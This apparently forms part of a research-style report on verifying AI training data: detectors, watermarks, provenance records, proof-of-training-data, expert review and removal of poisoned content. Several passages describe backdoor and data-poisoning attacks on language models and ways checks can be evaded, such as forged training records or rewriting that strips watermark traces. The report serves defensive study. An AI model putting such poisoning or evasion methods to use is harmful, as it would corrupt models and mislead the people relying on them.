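Whether a 5% false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on what a company does with flagged texts. If it dismisses the people who submitted them, more honest people than dishonest ones would lose their jobs (475 against 450, with one submission each). If it only leaves the texts out of the training set, it loses 5% of its good material but cuts the machine-written share of the set from 5% to under 0.6%, which may be worthwhile.

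Repeated checks make false accusations more likely. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written answers and its errors are independent, a contractor who writes 200 answers without AI has an 87% chance of being flagged at least once. The errors probably aren't independent, since a person whose style resembles a chatbot's will be flagged repeatedly. In that case, a second flag on the same contractor adds little evidence, although it looks like confirmation.

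So a company can reasonably forbid detectors without thinking that all of them are bad. According to the instructions that Cox obtained, reviewers should judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work instead of one clue. Mercor says it invests heavily in tools that detect misuse, but doesn't say which tools or how often they are wrong. The Scale AI supervisors who used ZeroGPT had an easy way to sort through a lot of spam. A moderate error rate might have been acceptable for that purpose, but a result from such a detector would not have been good grounds for refusing to pay someone.

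### Watermarks

A text watermark avoids some of this guesswork because the developer adds it while the model is writing. At each position, software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to choose which possible next tokens to favour. For example, if the model gives "usually" and "normally" a probability of 0.5 each and the key favours "usually", the software draws two candidates at random using those probabilities and outputs "usually" if it comes up at least once, which happens 75% of the time. After other words the key favours "normally", so neither word becomes more common overall and readers don't notice the watermark.

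Anyone who has the key can work out which word it favoured at each position and count how often the text uses that word. In 100 choices like this one, a human author would match the key about 50 times, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, and the watermarked model would match it about 75 times. A human author would reach 75 matches by luck in about one in 3.5 million texts. Unlike a detector's score, that probability follows from the design of the test and doesn't depend on the author's style or first language.

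This is a simplified version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind described in Nature in 2024. The real system puts more candidates through a knockout tournament with several rounds. The Decoder reports that Google uses SynthID-Text in the Gemini app and website and has released the code.

The watermark is weak where the model has little choice of words. If the model gives "weekly" a probability of 0.99 and "daily" 0.01, the printed word matches the key only 51% of the time. A table of doses therefore carries almost no watermark, although the advice around it may carry a strong one. Editing also weakens the watermark. If someone replaces 40 of the 100 chosen words, the expected number of matches falls from 75 to at most 65, and each new word also disturbs the pattern in the words after it.

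Hardly anyone outside Google can test Gemini's text for a SynthID watermark. *SynthID Detector*, Google's announcement of a portal for early testers, said that the portal would accept text. But a reply in *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, says that the portal handles only images, video and audio and that no public tool exists for Gemini's text. The reply appears to come from Google staff. The released code works only for people who run their own model with their own key. Earlier in the thread, another reply said that text from Gemini's programming interface had no watermark, and a correction then said that it did.

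Other developers are following, largely because of the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required providers to put machine-readable marks in certain outputs, according to Silicon Canals. InfoQ (2026) reports that Claude's text now has a watermark on the web, in the programming interface and on partners' clouds, and that the watermark doesn't record who the customer was. OpenAI announced on 5 October, in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), that it was extending its marking to text in the EU.

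A watermark is strong evidence that a particular model produced the wording. A data company learns little from finding none, because the text may come from an older model, an openly available one run without a watermark, or a chatbot whose watermark key the company doesn't have. OpenAI's checking tool for images and audio gives no verdict when it finds no mark.

### Traces in the next model

A model trained on watermarked text learns a slight preference for the watermark's favoured words, and someone with the key can look for that preference in what the model writes. Tom Sander and colleagues called this "radioactivity" in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). With access to the fine-tuned model's parameters, they could detect it with a false-alarm probability below one in 100,000, even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

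In 2025 Sander and other colleagues used the effect to test whether a model had trained on a benchmark's questions. They had a watermarking model reword the questions, then pretrained models with one billion parameters on text that included the reworded versions. The test worked when the models had seen the questions often enough to raise their scores noticeably. The same year, Leyi Pan and colleagues showed that targeted rewriting of the training text can remove the trace entirely, so finding no trace doesn't rule out machine-written training data.

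Someone who already has a contractor's answers can more easily test those directly. Radioactivity is useful when the training data is secret and only the model is available. A chatbot developer could use it to look for signs that a competitor had trained on its output, though the developer couldn't tell from the trace whether the competitor did so deliberately or bought the text from contractors who had pasted it into their answers.

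### Watching people work

Many of the judgements that developers buy contain no prose. When a physician clicks "answer B is better", there is no text for a detector or watermark test to examine, and the clicks themselves may not reveal whether a chatbot made them. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced one person at a time with a language model in groups that had rated the same items. Agreement within the group stayed practically the same for film ratings, but the researchers could not establish this for statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

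An employer who wants to know how someone reached a judgement therefore has to look at how the person worked. Timing is the easiest evidence to collect. If a contractor submits a 300-word critique two minutes after opening the task, she would have had to write 150 words a minute, which is faster than almost anyone types. But she may have drafted it elsewhere. Keystroke records can show whether she typed and revised the text or pasted it, and Pangram offers a similar replay for Google Docs. Neither these records nor screenshots can show whether she was copying from another screen.

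They also record more than the employer needs. A screenshot may capture a patient's file or a private message, and a keystroke record may include sentences the writer deleted. Software can identify people by their typing rhythm, so even a record without names may not be anonymous. Expert-data companies don't publish how often their monitoring catches chatbot use or leads to a false accusation, so it is hard to say whether the intrusion is justified.

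Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation before imposing a penalty. An interviewer could ask a rheumatologist why her rubric deducts points for ignoring kidney function, and what she would change for an older patient. Interviews are less intrusive than constant recording, but they take up expert time. Interviewing the author of each of the 545 flagged submissions for twenty minutes, at $150 an hour, would cost about $27,000, not including the interviewers' pay. An interview also tests whether the expert understands the rubric rather than whether she wrote it, though her understanding may matter more to the developer.

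None of these methods shows whether the dose is correct, because the rheumatologist may type every word herself, from memory and on camera, and still mistakenly write "daily".

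## Can the origin and history of training data be verified?

A detector has to guess how a text was written because the finished text contains no record of it. If the people who write, edit and pass on a text keep records as they go, a developer can check those instead. Provenance is the record of who made a piece of data, when, from what, and how anyone changed it afterwards.

### Hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, called a hash. A common one, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always has the same hash, but changing "weekly" to "daily" in one sentence gives a completely different one. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible values, about 10⁷⁷, so nobody can realistically find a second file with the same hash by trial and error.

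Suppose a developer takes a snapshot of a million web pages on 1 March. The developer computes a hash for each page, then one more hash of the whole list. Anyone who has that last hash can check later whether a copy of the snapshot is exact. If it isn't, the list of page hashes shows which pages differ.

Such a list would have stopped the lapsed-domain substitution described earlier. The domain's new owner can put anything at the old address, but the download program will reject a file with the wrong hash.

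A dataset's builders could use a "perceptual" hash, which is designed to stay the same after small changes, to lose fewer of the harmless pictures that site owners have resized. But Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could alter a poisoned picture until it had the expected perceptual hash. When a dataset consists only of web addresses, researchers may also use different data under the same name. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), so many links in the LAION image collection no longer work that studies using copies of it are probably using different parts.

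Web pages change even more often than pictures. When a clinic updates the opening hours on a page, the page's hash changes, although the dose listed there stays the same. Hashes therefore work best for text when someone stores the pages, as Common Crawl does.

A hash can reveal only changes made after someone computes it. If the clinic's page already had "daily" on 1 March, the wrong dose will pass every later check. So will a vandalised Wikipedia article that gets into a scheduled copy. Anyone who can replace both the file and the published hash can defeat the check, so the user also needs to know who published the hash.

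### Signatures and Content Credentials

A digital signature ties a hash to a signer. In RSA, one of the older methods, the signer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. In simplified form, the signature s of a file with hash h is

s = hᵈ mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Anyone can then check that

sᵉ mod n = h

With toy values of n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a file with hash 4 gets the signature 4⁷ mod 33 = 16. A reader computes 16³ mod 33, gets 4, and accepts the file. If someone changes the file and its hash becomes 5, the numbers no longer match, and only a person who knows d can make a new signature. In real use, n has more than 600 digits, so working out d from the published numbers is practically impossible.

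The most prominent system for signing media is Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. C2PA (2025) describes a credential as a set of statements about a file, a claim that connects them to the signer, and a signature. One required statement lists actions such as "created" or "edited". Another, the "hard binding", ties the credential to the exact file, usually with a hash. The credential can also list earlier versions of the file, or a prompt someone gave to an AI system. An independent time-stamping service can confirm that the file existed at a certain time. Software checks the signer's certificate against a list of trusted issuers.

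If a journal signs its article on methotrexate and a clinic changes the dose in its copy, the credential stops being valid. But the clinic can also delete the credential, and an unsigned page won't look suspicious as long as most pages are unsigned. C2PA states that credentials don't establish whether the recorded history is true. For example, a physician can paste in a chatbot's answer, sign it as her own work, and have a valid credential.

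Plain text is a poor fit for this system because, unlike a photograph or a PDF, it has no separate place to store extra data. Older C2PA guidance treated text as unable to hold a credential and suggested keeping the credential in a separate repository. According to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, version 2.4 of the standard lets a publisher attach a credential in three ways: in the code of a web page, in a labelled block within a structured file, or as invisible characters within the text itself.

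C2PA's use of invisible characters is controversial. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes 256 "variation selectors", which normally choose between different forms of the character before them. C2PA uses each one to represent a possible value of a byte, so a credential of 5,000 bytes would add 5,000 invisible characters, about as many as there are in 800 words of English. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a discussion paper for the committee that maintains Unicode, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that using variation selectors this way breaks the standard's rules.

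The curation pipeline is a bigger obstacle for training data. Text extraction removes the web page's code, along with any credential in it, and the extracted text no longer matches a hash of the original page. A developer could check the credential as soon as the crawler saves the page and store the result with the text. The Dolma 3 pipeline, as Graf and colleagues described it, does not include this check.

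### Missing and wrong documentation

Most datasets come with documentation rather than signatures, and that documentation is often incomplete. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) audited 1,858 datasets from 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data in *The Data Provenance Initiative*. With help from legal experts, they traced each dataset's sources, creators and licence.

More than 70% of the licences on GitHub and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, were "unspecified". Of the Hugging Face licences the team analysed, 66% fell into a different category of permitted use from the original author's licence, and many were more permissive. The team reduced the unspecified share from 72% to 30% by checking the original papers and web pages. Much of the missing information therefore existed but had been lost as developers combined and repackaged one another's datasets.

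A later audit by the same initiative, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap* (2024), covered text, speech and video. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the content across all the datasets came from sources that restricted commercial use.

A dataset with the wrong licence can still give correct drug doses. But a licence is one of the easier things to check, because the original is usually public. If so many are missing or wrong, a label such as "written by physicians" also deserves some doubt, since a buyer often has no original to compare it with. Mahari and colleagues recorded which collections contained text from OpenAI's models, but they had to rely mostly on what the datasets' creators disclosed, so their record would not include text from a contractor who secretly used ChatGPT.

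### Text from before ChatGPT

A dataset's date is useful documentation. If a dataset from 2021 matches a hash published that year, nobody can have added chatbot answers to it since. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so developers who want human writing often look for text from before then. John Graham-Cumming, a British programmer, keeps a public list of such collections. He named it after low-background steel, which scientists value because it was made before the first nuclear tests and contains less radioactive contamination.

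A page's date must come from an archive, because the website's owner can print any date on the page. Common Crawl has saved pages since 2008 and records when it captured each one. Its early releases contain some machine-written text, such as automatic translations and spam, and releases since 2020 could include text from GPT-3, which OpenAI began offering that year. But machines wrote much less of the web in those years than they do now.

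Old text lacks recent expert knowledge. US regulators first approved lecanemab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, in January 2023. An archive that ends in late 2022 may include its trial results but has nothing about what doctors learned from prescribing it. Such archives also contain errors, including Wakefield's paper on vaccines and the old advice on peanuts. A developer could use them for subjects that change slowly and spend its money on checking recent material, but it would need specialists to identify the slow-changing subjects.

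### A chain of custody for paid work

Developers who buy expert data can ask for better records, because they can set conditions before the work begins. Courts require a chain of custody for physical evidence, which is a record of everyone who handled it. A similar record for a physician's rubric on methotrexate could look like this:

| Step | What to record | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
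| Identity and credentials | Licence number, confirmed with the medical board, and a live identity check | She lets someone else use her account |
| Writing | Account, times, drafts and any AI tools she declares | She copies from a chatbot on another screen |
| Review | Reviewer, decision, and whether he saw a suggested answer | He approves the rubric without reading it |
| Revision | Old and new wording, who changed it and why | The "correction" is wrong |
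| Delivery | Hash of the final file, signed by the supplier and checked by the buyer | Someone changed the file before the supplier signed it |

To make later tampering visible, the supplier can link the entries. The hash of each entry then covers both its own content and the hash of the entry before it:

Hᵢ = hash(entryᵢ, Hᵢ₋₁)

If someone changes "weekly" to "daily" in the second of five entries, the last four hashes all change. The supplier could recalculate them to hide the change, so the buyer should keep its own copy of the latest hash.

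The record of where training data came from is least reliable at the point when a person writes the data. People rent out their accounts, so an identity check at registration doesn't establish who does the work months later. Repeating the check before each task would help, but a physician who passes it can still paste in a chatbot's answer.

The records may also be split between companies. Mercor (2026) says many of its customers have experts work on the customers' own platforms. Mercor then presumably holds the evidence of who the physician is and the customer holds her drafts, so someone investigating a bad rubric would need records from both.

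### The breach at Mercor

A break-in at Mercor in March 2026 showed how hard it is for outsiders to learn what happened to expert data. According to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026), a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services, to steal login credentials. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

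Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected experts available from the state of Massachusetts, is the firmest evidence of what the intruder did. The intruder had access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data, including personal information. The public copy is blank where each letter named the kind of information taken.

Mercor published the results of its investigation on 25 June. It said that only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, but gave no number. One percent would be close to 50,000 people. Mercor also said that the effect on customers' information was very limited and that no employee data was affected.

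Other accounts suggest a larger theft. Nolan reports that Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* puts the gang's claim at hundreds of gigabytes. The gang published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Unconfirmed reports said customers' datasets might have leaked too.

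Contractors have also sued Mercor, alleging that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Mercor disputes the claims and calls them speculative. If the contractors are right, the theft could weaken future identity checks, because a recording of a physician's face and voice would help someone impersonate her.

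None of these sources reports that the intruder altered any data, so the public evidence supports theft, not data poisoning. But Mercor has not said in its statement or notice whether investigators looked for changes to rubrics and examples, and stolen credentials sometimes let an intruder edit files as well as copy them. A customer with hashes from before 24 March could check them against the files Mercor holds now. To check work that experts did during the breach, the customer would need the complete chain of entries.

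The customers' reactions don't settle the question. Mercor said in June that all frontier labs had increased their work with it over the previous few months. But Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta said it had ended its work with Mercor. The two statements seem to conflict unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. Neither company has published what it checked.

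### Checking a developer's claim about its data

Even if a supplier keeps perfect records of its data, the public has only the developer's word that it trained a model on that data alone. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a model's parameters.

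Such procedures build on an earlier idea called proof of learning, which *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains. During training, the developer saves a copy of the parameters at regular intervals, called a checkpoint, and records which examples it used in between. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, Wᵢ, trains on the recorded examples, and gets its own version of the next one, W′ᵢ₊₁. It accepts the record if the two versions are close enough:

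‖W′ᵢ₊₁ − Wᵢ₊₁‖ ≤ ε

The tolerance ε is needed because different computers round numbers slightly differently.

Repeating every interval would mean training the whole model again, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to manage training data, points out. A verifier could check a random sample instead. If a share f of the intervals is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false interval is about

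1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Fifty checks would have a 99.5% chance of finding a false interval if 10% of the intervals were false, but only a 5% chance if the developer trained on undeclared documents in just one interval out of 1,000. This is a serious limit because 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor.

Choi and colleagues add a check that needs less computation. It relies on models temporarily overfitting to the data they were just trained on. For example, a model's penalty on a page about methotrexate tends to be unusually low just after training on that page and to rise again later. The verifier can measure this by running saved checkpoints, without any new training. If a developer claims to have used the page in the third interval but the penalty doesn't dip there, the claim is probably false.

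The developer must also commit in advance to a random seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the order of the examples. Otherwise the developer could try many seeds and pick one that made a false record look right. In experiments, the procedures caught all the attacks then known from proof-of-learning research and several new ones.

They still leave large gaps. The verifier has to confirm that the first checkpoint was untrained, because a developer could train on private data first and start the official record afterwards. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), the protocol also doesn't work when the data isn't fully known before training, as in reinforcement learning. That excludes one of the main uses of expert rubrics, in which software scores answers that the model writes during training. The same paper lists as an open problem how to prove that a developer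 did not use a particular dataset.

Someone might also construct a second, false training record that leads to the same final parameters. A verifier who accepted both records would reach contradictory conclusions about which examples the model had trained on. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* finds that existing forgeries are easy to detect because the substituted examples don't change the parameters in quite the same way as the real ones, but it does not rule out better forgeries.

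Commercial developers would probably be reluctant to give anyone their checkpoints and data. Zero-knowledge proofs could make this unnecessary, since they let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer first commits to a dataset and a model and proves that it trained the model on the dataset. An auditor can then request the result of a calculation on the hidden data, such as how many pages came from the Pravda network.

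These proofs are far too slow for large models. Kaizen, another such system, was reported in 2024 to take about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with ten million parameters. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and today's language models are thousands of times larger.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) raises the more basic objection that verifying the training means little without credible information about the data. Even a valid proof that a developer trained on exactly the rubrics it bought would not show whether a chatbot wrote some of them.

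### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires much less than this kind of proof. Since 2 August 2025, companies that release general-purpose AI models have had to publish a summary of the content used for training. For models already on the market by then, companies have until 2 August 2027. The amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed other parts of the Act but did not change these dates. The European Commission has been able to enforce the requirement with fines since August 2026.

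The Commission's template for the summary covers public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. For scraped websites, large companies must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. If a developer scraped ten million domains, it would list one million, and a small clinic's site would probably not be among them. Even if it were, the summary would not show which page the developer used, or whether that page had the right dose. Developers write their own summaries and don't have to publish hashes that would let outsiders check them.

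The Act's marking duty, mentioned earlier, has a different purpose. It comes from Article 50 and covers synthetic text, images, audio and video. Under the amendments, systems on the market before 2 August 2026 must comply by 2 December 2026. The duty doesn't apply to systems that only help with standard editing, so a rheumatologist's text may carry no mark if AI only corrected the grammar. Constable and Hadley expected Microsoft to argue that the rule should not be enforced for plain text.

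Article 50 also requires those who publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest to disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. A clinic could therefore publish a chatbot's summary without a label if an editor approved it first. The disclosure rule doesn't cover a contractor who privately submits a chatbot's rubric to a data company, although the contract may forbid doing so. The chatbot's provider still has to mark the text, but rewriting the text may remove a watermark, and a credential stored in a separate file is lost when someone copies only the words.

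Government guidance on data security is more detailed but voluntary. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*. They advise organisations to track where their data comes from, check it with hashes, and sign each authorised revision. Following this advice would make it much easier for a developer to detect tampering after a breach like Mercor's. But the guidance gives outsiders no right to see the records, and signing a rubric doesn't correct a mistake the physician made when writing it.

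## Can false content be found and removed?

A company that buys rubrics can pay other experts to check them for mistakes. Experts can't read billions of web pages, so developers rely on software to check those. If a false claim gets past these checks, the developer has to repair the trained model.

### Reviewing paid work

Data companies often hide questions with known answers among a contractor's ordinary tasks. Suppose a physician grades model answers about drug doses, and the company knows the right grade for 50 of them. A careful physician who errs 5% of the time will get two or three of the 50 wrong on average, while a careless one who errs 20% of the time will get about ten wrong. If the company investigates anyone with six or more mistakes, it will catch 95% of the careless physicians and investigate only 4% of the careful ones. If it hid only ten questions and investigated anyone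 with two or more mistakes, it would miss 38% of the careless ones.

The method depends heavily on an accurate answer key. If the key is wrong on three of the 50 questions, the careful physician loses three marks on questions she answered correctly, and her chance of being investigated rises from 4% to about 42%. The company also has to stop contractors from using a chatbot to pass. It could choose questions that chatbots get wrong, but those questions are more likely to have wrong answers in the key, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam.

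Hidden questions test the contractor, so a good contractor's mistakes still get through. To catch those, the company can have two people review each example. If each misses 20% of the faulty examples and their errors are independent, both miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. In general, if each reviewer misses a share m and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

share missed by both = m² + ρm(1 − m)

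If each reviewer misses 20% of false examples (m = 0.2), both reviewers miss 4% of them when their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), 12% when ρ = 0.5 and 20% when ρ = 1. If two physicians paste each example into the same chatbot and accept its verdict, ρ = 1, so the company gains nothing by paying the second physician.

Reviewers also object to sound work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 examples are faulty, each reviewer misses 20% of those, and each wrongly objects to 5% of the rest. If their errors are independent, the results are roughly these:

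| | Faulty examples | Sound examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers object | 64 | 2 |
| One objects | 32 | 86 |
| Neither objects | 4 | 812 |

If the company drops every example that an expert objected to, it keeps only four faulty ones but loses 88 sound ones. It could instead send the 118 examples on which the first two experts disagreed to a third, a step called adjudication. If she is as accurate as the others, she saves about 82 of the sound examples but lets through about six more faulty ones. That tradeoff may be good for examples about arthritis in general but bad for examples about lethal doses.

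Double review works best when the question is simple and the reviewers can't influence each other. Tian and Rizoiu had two people label 660 answers about capital cities without knowing which model had been trained on false statements. The two labelers agreed on 656 answers (kappa 0.988). But judging whether a treatment plan is sound is much harder than seeing which city an answer names.

### Comparing claims with a knowledge graph

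Medicine has large databases of accepted facts that software can search. One kind, the knowledge graph, stores each fact as a triplet of two concepts and the relation between them, such as "methotrexate / may treat / rheumatoid arthritis". Alber and colleagues planted misinformation in a corpus and also used such a graph to screen what models write.

The system first uses GPT-4 to list a passage's medical claims as triplets. A smaller model then finds the nearest concepts and relations in the graph, so that "lung cancer" matches "lung carcinoma". If the graph doesn't contain the resulting triplet, the software treats the claim as false. It reverses the verdict for negative statements. For example, it accepts "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" because the graph doesn't list aspirin as a possible treatment for it.

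The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages (its sensitivity), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision). For single claims, sensitivity was 81.3% and precision was 79.7%. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* also gives an overall accuracy of 78.1% for passages. If the three passage figures come from the same test set, about 71% of its passages were harmful, and the check wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless ones.

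That false-alarm rate makes the check a poor filter for a corpus, where most passages are harmless. If ten of 1,000 passages were harmful, the check would flag about nine of them and about 560 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would be harmful. Alber and colleagues tested the check only on models' output.

Gaps in the graph probably cause most of the errors. The graph had 416,302 triplets, which another team's software had extracted from medical papers. When the researchers tested claims taken directly from the graph, along with scrambled versions, the check was almost perfect. Extracting claims from real passages by hand instead of with GPT-4 improved the results only slightly. A second graph, based on a thesaurus of medical terms, did worse because it contained only about 11% of the true relationships.

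The software would treat a correct report of a newly discovered side effect as false until someone added that side effect to the graph. A triplet also can't show that experts disagree about a claim, so a disputed treatment is either in the graph or missing from it. A simple triplet has no room for a dose either, so a passage that wrongly recommends daily methotrexate for arthritis could pass because methotrexate does treat arthritis.

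A graph built from published papers can also contain their errors. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues studied whether someone could use a model to write a false abstract that would introduce errors into such a graph.

### Filtering a corpus

Developers could also ask a language model to judge whether each page is accurate. Models helped Epoch AI and OpenAI find faults in benchmarks, where people could review what the models flagged, but a training corpus is too large for people to check more than a tiny sample.

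If one page in 10,000 contains a planted falsehood and an AI model screening the pages wrongly rejects 1% of the sound ones, it removes about 100 sound pages for every false one in the corpus. Losing 1% of ordinary pages hardly matters, but these models can mistake rare true facts for errors, so many of the lost pages could be reports of rare diseases or new side effects.

A judge may also rely too much on a source's reputation. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) is about this problem in fact-checking models. It argues that reliability labels should not decide verdicts, partly because people dispute the ratings and someone could manipulate them.

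Graf and colleagues propose, but do not test, several remedies for false comments that get through ordinary quality filters. A developer could filter comments more strictly than the article above them, or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account.

Another proposal is to compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added user comments as riskier. A similar comparison could reveal that "weekly" on a clinic's page changed to "daily" after five years. But it would also flag honest corrections, such as the new advice on peanuts, and it can't help with pages that have no earlier copy, which would include most pages of a newly built propaganda network.

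Site owners can block or remove some false content by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people post and moderating comments. WordPress, a popular program for managing websites, ran 85.2% of the pages with comments in Graf and colleagues' data, so making its default settings safer could protect a large part of the web.

### Source labels in training

Instead of removing doubtful pages, a developer could label each page with its source. Models normally train on text without such labels. As a result, they can tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style, according to *The SMeL Test* (2025), a media literacy benchmark on which recent models did poorly.

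In metadata conditioning, the developer puts a label, such as the page's web address, in front of each document. The training objective from the first section becomes

L(θ) = − Σ log P(token | source label, all earlier tokens in the document; θ)

A model that sees each page's web address during training can learn that "daily" is likely on one site and "weekly" on another. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that models trained this way learned more from the same amount of data. Users could also steer them by putting a suitable address in the prompt.

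But the method also worked when the researchers replaced the addresses with meaningless codes. They concluded that the labels mainly help a model group documents by source, which it can do without learning which documents are accurate. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested the method on artificial languages and found that it can make a model worse at some tasks. A model that has relied on labels is less able to tell what kind of text it is reading from a short passage alone.

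Source-aware training teaches a model to name the training document a claim came from. *The SMeL Test* describes the existing models trained with document labels as small proofs of concept without modern post-training.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence on reliability in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each statement began with one of two random tags. Elsewhere in the training data, questions and answers always matched the statements under one tag and always contradicted those under the other.

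The researchers then trained the model on new aliases under both tags, this time without questions and answers. Afterwards it drew more on the statements under the tag that had been reliable. The tags were random strings, so the model could have learned the difference only from its earlier training. The effect was small but statistically significant, and stronger in larger models.

In a test that asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did even better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable one. This is hard to explain, but the model may have mainly learned to discount the unreliable tag. The tags also matched the truth perfectly in the main experiment. The effect weakened when the researchers made the match less exact, as it would be with real websites, which all make some errors.

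This may explain why citing famous institutions made little difference when Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts. Their documents claimed authority, but nothing in the training data linked such claims to accuracy. To teach a model to give medical journals more weight than forums, a developer might need many examples where the journal was right and the forum wrong. Nobody has yet shown that this works in a large commercial model.

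### Tracing an answer to the training text

If a model gives a dangerous dose, its developer will want to know which training documents the dose came from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the complete training data of OLMo, an open family of models. The training data for the 32-billion-parameter version contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

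The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data. To do this quickly, it uses an index of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so it can look up a phrase much like a word in a dictionary. Each step halves the remaining entries, so searching 4.6 trillion of them takes about 42 steps. The tool keeps the stretches that are long or contain unusual words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and lists the most relevant first. The whole process takes about 4.5 seconds on average for an answer of 458 tokens.

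Exact matching fails when a model rewords what it learned. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after renaming the variables. OLMoTrace worked well on stretches of seven tokens, but on stretches longer than 15 it ranked the true source much lower than another method did. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that also appeared in many other files. A reworded sentence about methotrexate would probably be hard to trace for the same reason.

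Even an exact match doesn't show that a document caused the answer. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the results as causes or as supporting evidence. A page with "methotrexate daily" may be one of many in the training data, and the model might have given the same answer without it.

Influence estimates address the question of cause. The direct way to measure a document's influence would be to train the model again without it, which is far too expensive to do for every document. Researchers instead calculate how training on the document would move the model's parameters, and compare that with the movement that would make the answer more probable. In simplified form,

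influence ≈ g(document) · g(answer)

where each g is a list of numbers giving the direction of movement, scaled to length 1. The result is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied a refined version to a model with eight billion parameters and its full training corpus of 160 billion tokens. They checked the results by training the finished model for one more step on each retrieved passage and measuring how much more probable the answer became.

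The passages that stated a fact were often not the ones that most affected the model's answer. Keyword search was better than the influence method at finding passages that stated the fact, but worse at finding those that changed the answer. Some influential passages only mentioned the same names or made a common type of answer more likely. The influential passages overlapped more with those that stated the fact in larger models and after more training.

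A wrong answer about methotrexate could therefore come less from a planted page than from thousands of accurate pages about other drugs that patients take daily, so deleting the planted page might change very little. Outsiders can't use either method on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because both require the training data, and influence estimates also require the model's parameters.

### Retraining and unlearning

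The most thorough repair is to remove the false documents and retrain the model, but this works only if the developer finds enough of them. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any poisoned data left behind can create the same backdoor in the new model. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor. If someone planted 500 and the developer found 200, the remaining 300 could still create one.

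The k/(k + m) formula gives a similar result for a false claim about a rare drug interaction. With 20 planted pages against three genuine reports, training pushes the model towards giving the false claim a probability of 87%. Removing half of the planted pages lowers that probability only to 77%, and removing 18 of the 20 still leaves it at 40%.

Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of chosen training examples without retraining the model from scratch. Some methods need only part of the poisoned data. Unlearning with Potion reduced accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses estimates of how training examples influenced the model to help remove poison. But results vary widely. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on image classifiers, assuming that the developer had already identified the bad examples. One method kept the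 classifier accurate when removing the effect of 2,500 wrong labels, but not 5,000.

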